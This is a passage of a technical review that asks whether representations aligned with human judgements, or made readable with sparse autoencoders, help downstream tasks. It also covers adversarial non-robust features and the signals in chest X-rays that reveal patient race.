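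The conflict with the U-shaped relation is smaller than it looks, because people judged different things in the two studies. In one, they judged how similar the objects in two photographs were, and in the other, how visible a distortion was. A good classifier should give clean and noisy photographs of a dog similar representations, even though a person can see the noise at once. Augmentation is used to train this kind of invariance. A network can therefore move closer to people's judgements about objects while moving away from their judgements about image quality. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also measured accuracy on ImageNet, not on new tasks, so their result does not show that the less aligned networks transfer better.

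### How much the level of the judgements explains

The level of abstraction accounts well for the results with NIGHTS. The clearest support comes from simple synthetic images where the task is to identify a shape's location or orientation, properties that resemble the pose and layout that vary in NIGHTS. Sundaram and colleagues found that linear probes improved for all six representations, by 13 to 22 points on location and 5 to 10 on orientation. The probing method cannot explain these gains, because the same kind of probe did worse on flowers and pets.

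This explanation accounts less well for THINGS. If judgements about broad categories help with tasks about categories, training on them should have improved classification in both projects. It did in AligNet, but the simpler procedure lowered DINO's accuracy on the sampled tasks. The level of the judgements and how much of the original representation the training preserves therefore both matter. The evidence that low-level judgements help with low-level tasks is even weaker. Training on BAPPS had little effect on counting and retrieval, as the explanation predicts, but neither project tested it on a task that depends on sharpness or noise.

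Robust networks, which are trained without human judgements, also improve on some tasks and get worse on others. They gain most on small, blurry pictures and, when $\varepsilon$ is large, lose most on tasks such as telling bird species apart. Training on NIGHTS also harms fine-grained classification, but it does so by rewarding similarity in pose and colour rather than resistance to small pixel changes. In both cases, invariance hurts tasks that depend on the ignored differences, an effect Xiao and colleagues measured with rotated pictures.

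A representation can therefore become closer to human perception in more than one way. People can see that two photographs show different breeds, that both dogs are lying down and that one picture is blurred, and the question a researcher asks them determines which of these observations the network learns to reflect. The biologist who needs to distinguish grass from sand would want judgements in which the ground varied and people noticed it. Judgements based only on the animal could make her task harder.

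## Are the features people can understand also the useful ones?

Training on people's judgements changes which pictures a representation places close together, but each picture is still represented by a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that rewrites this vector as a few active features from a long list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models and called the SAEs' features "seemingly interpretable". These features could replace the original vector if people can interpret them and they contain the information a task needs.

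### From a dense vector to a few features

Let $h=R(x)$ be a representation of $d$ numbers. The SAE's encoder $f$ turns it into a code $z=f(h)$ of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$ and almost every entry of $z$ is zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as $\hat h=b+Dz$. The matrix $D$ is the dictionary. Each of its columns is one feature's direction, and $z_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ in the input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective:

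$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|h-b-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\,\Omega(z)\big].$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises codes with many active features, for example by adding up the absolute values in $z$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some SAEs instead keep the $K$ largest entries in $z$ and set the rest to zero. Training needs no labels or list of concepts.

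The method rests on the idea of superposition, which is that a network can store more concepts than it has coordinates if only a few concepts occur at once. Suppose a representation has two coordinates and the network uses three directions for three concepts:

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad d_3=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

The first coordinate rises with concept 1 and falls with the other two, so it belongs to no single concept. Because the three concept directions add up to zero, any linear score that is 0 for an empty input must give the three concepts scores that also add up to zero. It therefore can't be 1 for concept 1 and 0 for concepts 2 and 3. An encoder that computes $z_i=\max(0,\,d_i\cdot h)$ can produce those scores. For $h=d_1$, the three products are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the code is $(1,0,0)$.

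This works only when the concepts are sparse. If concepts 1 and 2 appear together, the code is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, which has the right concepts at half their strength. If all three appear equally, $h$ is zero, so none of them can be recovered.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate how much this matters at a realistic size, with a million concepts and 100 active at once. A nonlinear method could recover the active concepts from about 920 numbers, while a linear method would need about 20,000. Both figures come from formulas that leave out constant factors, so the contrast matters more than the exact values.

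People interpret a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most, then describing what those inputs share or asking a language model to do so. In an early application to images, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) used an SAE to find features in CLIP, matched each one to a name from a large vocabulary, and trained a classifier on the named features so that a person could see which of them led to a prediction.

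Like the product $ab$ in the XOR example, the code can make the information in $h$ easier for a probe to use, though it adds no new information about any label.

### Where does the feature fire, and what is it?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared six vision transformers to see whether more capable networks have features that people understand better. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP.

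The team trained an SAE for each network, with ten times as many features as the network's vector has dimensions, 38 of them active per image patch. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, all from different broad classes, they selected the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction. This gave about 500 to 1,300 different features per network.

Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heatmaps showing where it fires in the photographs. In the "where" test, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. In the "what" test, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

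Earlier studies used a multiple-choice test in which people saw example pictures and picked which of two new pictures activates a feature. Colin and colleagues repeated the test but replaced the examples that strongly activate the feature with uninformative pictures. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because the remaining examples still showed what the feature does not respond to, which helped people rule out the wrong answer. Because this baseline differs between networks, raw scores on the test can rank them wrongly.

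The "where" score compares the heatmap's value at the click with the rest of the heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value no higher than the heatmap's mean. Then

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $p_\mu=0.7$ and the click lands on a pixel at $p=0.91$, the score is 0.85. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but this is only roughly right. A click at a uniformly random pixel scores $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, or 0.40 in this example. Heatmaps with a small bright spot usually have a high $p_\mu$, so the scoring method slightly lowers the scores of features that fire in a small area.

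For the "what" test, plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and image crops around the places where the feature fires most. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives medians for the first three scores, with the "where" score multiplied by 100.

| Network | Where | What: plausibility | What: agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
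|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labels, on every measure of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were.

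The size of the gap depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom. The SAEs don't obviously explain the ranking, since those for ViT-S and ViT-B rebuilt their vectors equally well and SigLIP's was the most accurate of the six.

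### What six networks can show

Colin and colleagues then compared the scores with other properties of the networks. Each entry below is a correlation across the six.

| Property of the network | Where | What: plausibility | What: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling each pixel (segmentation) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which patches belong to one object (grouping) | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
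| Locality of its features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Agreement with people on broad categories (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement with people on finer similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

None of the nine correlations with task performance is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "orthogonal" to performance, with no trade-off between them. Six networks are too few to support this conclusion. With six points, a correlation has to be larger than 0.81 in size to pass the usual test. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval around −0.77 runs from about −0.97 to 0.11, and the one around −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54. Both intervals include zero as well as a severe trade-off. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.5 would require about 29 networks.

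All six correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, but they are not independent evidence because the three measures of understanding rise and fall together. The two networks that learned from labels also have more readable features and lower ImageNet accuracy than the four foundation models, so a difference in training could produce the negative correlations even if accuracy itself has no effect on readability. The pattern is less clear among the foundation models, where DINOv2 and SigLIP match CLIP's accuracy but score about eight points lower on the "where" test. The evidence is compatible with a trade-off but doesn't establish one, and the near-zero results on grouping suggest that any trade-off may depend on the task.

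The positive findings need the same caution because they come from the same six networks. Locality measures how concentrated a feature's heatmap is in a small part of the picture. Its correlation with the "where" score is 0.91, with an interval from about 0.38 to 0.99, so the strength of the relation is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The relation is also plausible, because people can more easily tell where a feature fires when it responds to a dog's ear than when it responds across half the picture. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, combines high capability with a fairly good "where" score.

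The result for broad categories is weaker. Colin and colleagues computed more than 30 correlations, so one or two would pass the significance test by chance, and those with THINGS pass it only narrowly. The same correlations on a second set of broad judgements were between 0.60 and 0.71 and did not pass. A conference abstract about the same protocol, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), adds that agreement on fine-grained similarity is high in all the networks. If so, agreement varies too little between networks for a correlation to show much, and tuning a network on NIGHTS could still change how readable its features are.

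The study compares whole networks. It doesn't compare readable and unreadable features within one network, because the team selected only features that mattered to a classifier.

### Giving a probe the readable features

A more direct test is to fit one probe to the readable features and another to the raw vector, and see which does better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

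A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer. The team took the last token's vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and passed it through the public SAEs. For each task, they selected the $k$ features (usually 16 or 128 out of thousands) whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic probe to those. They compared this probe with five methods that used the raw vector: logistic regression, logistic regression on the vector's main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

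The team measured AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. To see what a practitioner would gain by having SAE probes available, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data for each task and recorded its AUC on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues expected readable features to help more in difficult conditions, where a probe on the raw vector is more likely to fit irrelevant patterns. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and found no average improvement at any setting. SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when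 up to half of the training labels were wrong, and on eight tasks whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

Earlier positive results seem to have depended partly on weak baselines. When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes beat the raw-vector methods on 2.2% of the datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they received each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text while the raw-vector methods still saw only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the raw-vector methods gained a probe that learns which tokens to weight and both sides could choose between the last token and the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the choice of baseline may not explain every disagreement between published studies, because the studies also differ in models, data and feature selection.

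Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a single task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. They also tested on a shifted set of 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. A linear probe on the raw vector reached an AUC of 1.0 on held-out prompts of the training kind and above 0.999 on the shifted set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the shifted prompts. The team had predicted that the SAE probes would do better there, and it made SAE research a lower priority because of this and parallel studies.

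### Why the readable version loses

Using an SAE can reduce a probe's accuracy in two ways. First, the reconstruction $\hat h$ differs from $h$, so some information is lost. Second, the dictionary may lack a feature for the concept being probed, so the code can express that concept only through a combination of many other features, if at all.

Probing the rebuilt vector helps to distinguish the two. A linear probe with weights $w$ on $\hat h$ computes

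$$w^\top\hat h = w^\top b+(D^\top w)^\top z,$$

which is also a linear probe on the full code $z$, with weights $D^\top w$. If a probe does well on $h$ but badly on $\hat h$, the reconstruction has lost something the probe needs. If a probe does well on $\hat h$ but a probe on a few features does badly, the information is still in the code, and no small group of features captures it.

Smith and colleagues found that replacing the raw vector with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the linear probe's AUC by 0.0018 on ordinary test prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones. Testing only on ordinary prompts would have hidden most of the damage. Reconstruction error therefore matters, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between SAE probes and raw-vector probes. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of that gap, but reduced the AUC lost to reconstruction on shifted prompts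 only from 0.048 to 0.039. This suggests that part of the benefit came from better features for the task.

The two causes overlap, because a missing concept can itself add to reconstruction error. The SAE's objective weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. If an SAE accounts for 90% of the variance and a concept accounts for 1%, all of the concept's variance can fall within the 10% that the SAE misses.

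A dictionary can also lack a concept that it appears to have. One task in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French, and it did not fire at all on the French phrase. The main problem was that this feature, the most relevant one, was narrower than its description. The team had suspected that the SAE probe was relying on irrelevant features, but removing the ones that a language model ranked as least relevant raised the probe's AUC on the French texts by only 0.024.

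Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two more general versions of this. In splitting, several features share one concept. In absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a "dog" feature might not activate on poodles because a "poodle" feature already covers them, so a probe that used only the "dog" feature would miss them. An inactive feature therefore does not show that the information is absent.

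A third possibility, raised by Smith and colleagues, is that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe on a few features would perform poorly even with a perfect dictionary. They also note that a dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones, so choosing a few features does not guarantee choosing the right ones.

### Attempts to build a better dictionary

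Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers use synthetic data to study the dictionary separately. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in their synthetic data. Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another synthetic experiment, with 128 true features, in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 active features per input and 23.4% when it kept 50.

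Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data to swap the parts of an SAE one at a time. An SAE's encoder computes the code in a single pass. Their alternative, an algorithm called FISTA, searches for a sparse code separately for each input, by repeated small steps towards the minimum of

$$\tfrac12\|h-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

They tested each combination on new mixtures of familiar concepts. For example, concept 1 might always occur with concept 2 in training but with concept 3 in the test, so a probe that had learned to track concept 2 would fail. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave about 97% accuracy on the new mixtures. With a dictionary taken from an SAE, replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA did not meaningfully improve the results. The dictionary was therefore the main obstacle, since a better search cannot correct columns that point in the wrong directions.

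They also learned a dictionary with a classical method they call DL-FISTA, which alternates between finding codes and updating the dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, a probe on these codes reached 92% on the new mixtures, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw vector. With thousands of concepts, the method no longer found a good dictionary and did worse than the linear probe.

On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.79% with DL-FISTA, 95.62% with the raw vector and 94.63% with an SAE. DL-FISTA beat the SAE on every task and the raw vector on six. This is the best result for a sparse code in these comparisons, but its lead over the raw vector was only 0.17 points, and the tasks did not include new combinations of concepts, where the benefit was larger in the synthetic experiments. The experiment measured only accuracy. A test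 like the one by Colin and colleagues could settle whether people can understand DL-FISTA's features.

Newer SAE designs have brought little improvement so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probe performance that was not statistically significant. In a post titled *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team still considered it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of SAEs, as long as this isn't confused with believing that current SAEs work well.

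### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Features that people can understand have worked better than the alternatives in some comparisons. In 2024, Conmy and Nanda tried to make the language model GPT-2 XL write angrily by adding a vector to its activations. A single SAE feature for anger worked better than the vector that earlier researchers had used. For weddings, however, the SAE's version of the vector was slightly worse than the original. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a project in which labelled data were scarce, and switching off SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues regard most successes of this kind as niche, because they involve simple concepts that an SAE is likely to capture.

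The best case for readable features comes from a different sort of task, in which the researcher doesn't know beforehand which concepts to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all concern concepts the researcher has already named. Fitting a probe for harmful intent, for example, requires examples labelled for it. Someone who asks what distinguishes two collections of text has no such labels, but an SAE can provide a list of candidate answers.

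Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then checked their data and found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before fitting any of the probes, so the raw-vector probe performed well on new prompts partly because of a discovery made with an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop.

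They also found an SAE feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but its output often didn't match the labels. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of the labels in a sample to be wrong. On those sentences, the feature was much more accurate than logistic regression on the raw vector. Over all the sentences, the two had about the same accuracy, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right.

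These discoveries did not strictly require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues later found many of the mislabelled sentences with ordinary logistic regression. They also ran the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation, which would have led them to the full stops. The SAE's advantage is partly convenience, since public collections come with descriptions. An SAE may also be more informative, because it can list the full stops and the other differences separately, whereas an ordinary probe combines everything it relies on into one direction.

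## Which tasks need information that people cannot see?

Anyone could see the full stops in the AI-written texts once someone had pointed them out, but a classifier can also use patterns in pictures that people can't see even when they look for them. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, and training on people's judgements teaches it to represent pictures similarly if people found them alike. Both kinds of representation should therefore be weakest on tasks whose answer depends on something nobody can see.

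### Useful features and robustly useful ones

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise for tasks with two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the animal looks, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it tends to agree with the label on average over the data:

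$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps on ordinary inputs, and ordinary training rewards it, even though an attacker can alter an input to make the feature indicate the wrong label.

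Neither formula refers to people, so a feature is robust or fragile only relative to the permitted changes $\Delta$.

### Ten thousand faint clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already studied a model with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature $x_1$ equals the label $y$ 90% of the time and $-y$ otherwise, and each of 10,000 weak features is normally distributed with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

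Averaging the faint features reduces the noise. The average has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, the average has mean $-0.03y$ and the right sign only 0.13% of the time, although each faint feature has moved by only 6% of its standard deviation.

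| Feature | Accuracy | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature $x_1$ | 90% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| One faint feature | 51.2% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all faint features, rescaled | 99.87% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is the most useful feature in the table, and an attacker can reverse it completely. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier avoids this conflict, however much data it has. With these numbers, a classifier that gets a share $e$ of ordinary inputs wrong can get at most a share $9e$ of attacked inputs right, so 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs allows at most 9% under attack. They also prove that if the faint features are slightly stronger, with a mean of at least $0.04y$, adversarially training a linear classifier makes it exactly as accurate as $x_1$, with or without an attack.

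If a robust representation keeps only $x_1$, a probe can still predict $y$ from it 90% of the time, so $y$ is a poor test of what the representation has lost. A better test is a second label $t$, independent of $y$, that $x_1$ carries no information about. Suppose $t=1$ raises half of the faint features by 0.03 and lowers the other half by 0.03, and $t=-1$ does the reverse. Subtracting the average of the second half from the average of the first and dividing by two cancels the effect of $y$. The result has mean $0.03t$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives $t$ correctly 99.87% of the time. A probe on $x_1$ alone, however large, is right 50% of the time.

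The model is deliberately extreme. In a related model, where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, Ilyas and colleagues found that robust training gradually reduces the use of fragile directions as the permitted change grows. A network trained with a small permitted change might therefore keep much of the faint information. Combining the strong feature with the faint ones can also improve accuracy. In a variant of the model in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020), the best classifier uses both kinds and is right 94.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the robust kind alone.

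### Photographs that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They chose a new class for each training picture, added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the pictures look nearly unchanged but have the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

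In one version, the new class was chosen at random, so the visible content had almost no relation to the label. In another, a fixed rule gave every picture of one class the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible content would get the real test set wrong.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
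| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The fixed rule gives lower scores than random classes, but it provides stronger evidence. With random classes, the adversarial change might add faint traces of visible features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that obtained a small amount of accuracy from such traces. Under the fixed rule, these traces would have to outweigh visible content that points to the wrong answer.

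Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy on the real test set. When they used changes designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. After random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes, about 86% of these pictures went back to their original class, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial pictures. Some attacks therefore exploit quirks of a single network, while others change patterns that many networks have learned from the data.

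Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation for what the new network learns. Features in superposition overlap because there are more features than coordinates. An attacker can therefore activate many unrelated features slightly, and their overlaps add up to a large effect on the target. On this account, the altered pictures contain mixtures of features that are useful on ordinary pictures, so a network trained on them gains some real ability.

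Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 coordinates. They found that networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, so they looked for indirect evidence and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet-18s more accurately than those of ordinary ones. They do not claim to have shown that superposition is the only cause of vulnerability. If they are right about its role, a robust network has room for fewer features, and the lost features could include some that people can see.

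The accuracies in the table may not hold when a network is reused on pictures from other collections. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so they probably share cameras, file formats and ways of choosing a subject. A network can do well on such a test by using patterns that those other pictures would lack.

The claim that people cannot see these patterns at all is also an assumption. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the images.

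### What training without labels leaves out

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under more than one training method. They doubted that one method was enough, because a classifier will learn even a meaningless mark if an attacker adds it to every picture of one class.

Li and colleagues followed a second procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. The inversion search starts from one picture and changes it to bring its representation closer to that of a second, and the result gets the second picture's label. This result contains mainly non-robust features of the labelled class if the representation comes from an ordinary network, and mainly robust ones if it comes from a robust network. Li and colleagues trained networks on both kinds of picture with four methods: ordinary training on labels, contrastive learning,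 masked image modelling (filling in hidden parts of a picture) and diffusion (removing added noise). They then fitted linear probes.

For a set of features $g$ and a training method $T$, let $U(g,T)$ be the probe's accuracy, and let $U(T)$ be its accuracy when the network learns from the original pictures. The score is the worst ratio across the methods:

$$\min_{T}\;\frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}.$$

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. With ordinary supervised training, the non-robust features reached a ratio of 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the labels made a large difference. Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between different architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods.

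These results show that training without labels mostly fails to pick up the faint features. A picture in the non-robust set still looks like the unrelated picture it started from, and a network that has never seen the labels will mostly learn to represent that visible content. For instance, a network trained to fill in hidden patches reduces its error very little by getting an almost invisible pattern right. The features may still be in the pixels and predict the class, even if they aren't accessible from the representation in the sense used earlier for probes.

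A recent theory describes what decides this for methods that compare two altered copies of a picture. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, consider a label $Y$ that is equally often $1$ and $-1$. They measure how much of the task a representation $F$ keeps. If the coordinates of $F$ have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, their measure is

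$$B(F)=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\,Y F(X)\,]\big\|_2^2.$$

$B$ ranges from 0, when a linear probe can recover nothing about the label, to 1, when it can recover the label exactly. In the model with 10,000 faint clues, the representation that keeps only $x_1$ has $B=0.8^2=0.64$ for the label $y$ and $B=0$ for the label $t$.

Luthra and colleagues then prove that an idealised training objective with $r$ coordinates keeps the $r$ patterns that agree best between the two copies. Suppose the copies of a face differ by random colour changes. The smile stays almost the same in both copies but the hair colour does not, so the representation may keep the smile and lose the hair colour. People can see hair colour, so this kind of failure is not limited to tasks that need hidden information. A faint pattern would be lost for the same reason if cropping, blurring or colour changes destroyed it.

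If a frozen robust representation does badly on a task whose signal people cannot see, robustness may not be the reason. An ordinary self-supervised representation may do just as badly, so the comparison has to include both. The practical advice for such a task is to train or fine-tune a network on the task's own labels, since that is where the faint features proved useful.

Li and colleagues also found that networks trained in the ordinary way on the "robust" pictures resisted attacks poorly, and concluded that robust features alone may not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, an adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of the attacked pictures correctly, while a network trained on the robust pictures managed 2.0%. But they attribute the gap to non-robust features that the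 second network learned from the robust pictures, which were supposed to exclude them. If so, rewriting the pictures does not remove all the hidden information, and ordinary training can still find what remains.

### Race in a chest X-ray

The best-documented task of this kind comes from medicine. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The researchers treat race as a social category, distinct from genetic ancestry, so it is surprising that a scan reveals it. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing.

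| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a different dataset | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans from a different dataset | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms from a different dataset | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, with no picture | 0.64–0.65 |

Gichoya and colleagues report that radiologists widely believe the task is almost impossible for people. This professional opinion is weaker evidence than measured human performance, especially since people did better than expected at guessing computers' labels for adversarial images.

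The signal seems to be spread throughout the picture. A ninth of an X-ray was usually enough for almost the same accuracy as the whole, and removing the brightest pixels, which show bone, made little difference. Networks also did well on pictures filtered to remove coarse structure, even when no anatomy was recognisable, and on pictures filtered to remove fine detail, until the blurring became severe. These networks learned from filtered pictures, so they could adapt to whatever information was left. Accuracy stayed above chance even on pictures of 4 by 4 pixels.

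All of these networks learned from race labels. Race is much harder to predict from a representation trained for diagnosis. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, froze it, and fitted a predictor of race to its representation. The predictor's AUC was 0.639 on the same dataset and 0.623 on another.

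Freezing the network may not explain the whole drop from above 0.9. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views and one X-ray per patient, and balanced their main test set across four racial groups, all of which could make the task harder. Still, the results on training methods would lead us to expect a drop, since a representation can contain little of a signal that is plentiful in the pixels if training didn't require it. They also cite earlier work in which networks trained for diagnosis encoded about as much about race as a network trained on ImageNet.

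Gichoya and colleagues mention retinal photographs as another case, in which earlier researchers had predicted a patient's sex, age, blood-pressure problems and smoking.

### Hidden signals can be sturdy

Both X-ray studies used ordinary networks, so we can only predict that robust or human-aligned representations would fail on this task. This prediction is less certain than it would seem from the model with faint clues.

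A signal that people cannot see can still survive every change that adversarial training covers. Sutariya and Petersen cite a study that predicted race from an X-ray's histogram alone, meaning the number of pixels at each level of grey. A radiologist may miss a slight difference in overall brightness or contrast, but the difference affects so many pixels that its total size can be large. If that total exceeds the limit on image changes that Engstrom and colleagues used, their kind of training would not teach a network to ignore the difference. Such training would be more likely to remove the part of the signal in fine texture. A robust representation might therefore lose only some information about race.

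Whether aligning a representation with human judgements removes information people cannot see depends on which images they judged. If radiologists rated X-rays for similarity, training on their ratings would give similar representations to X-rays that differ only in ways the radiologists could not see. Training on judgements of computer-generated scenes, such as those in NIGHTS, would not directly affect X-rays in this way, but it could blur other distinctions, as it did between pet breeds.

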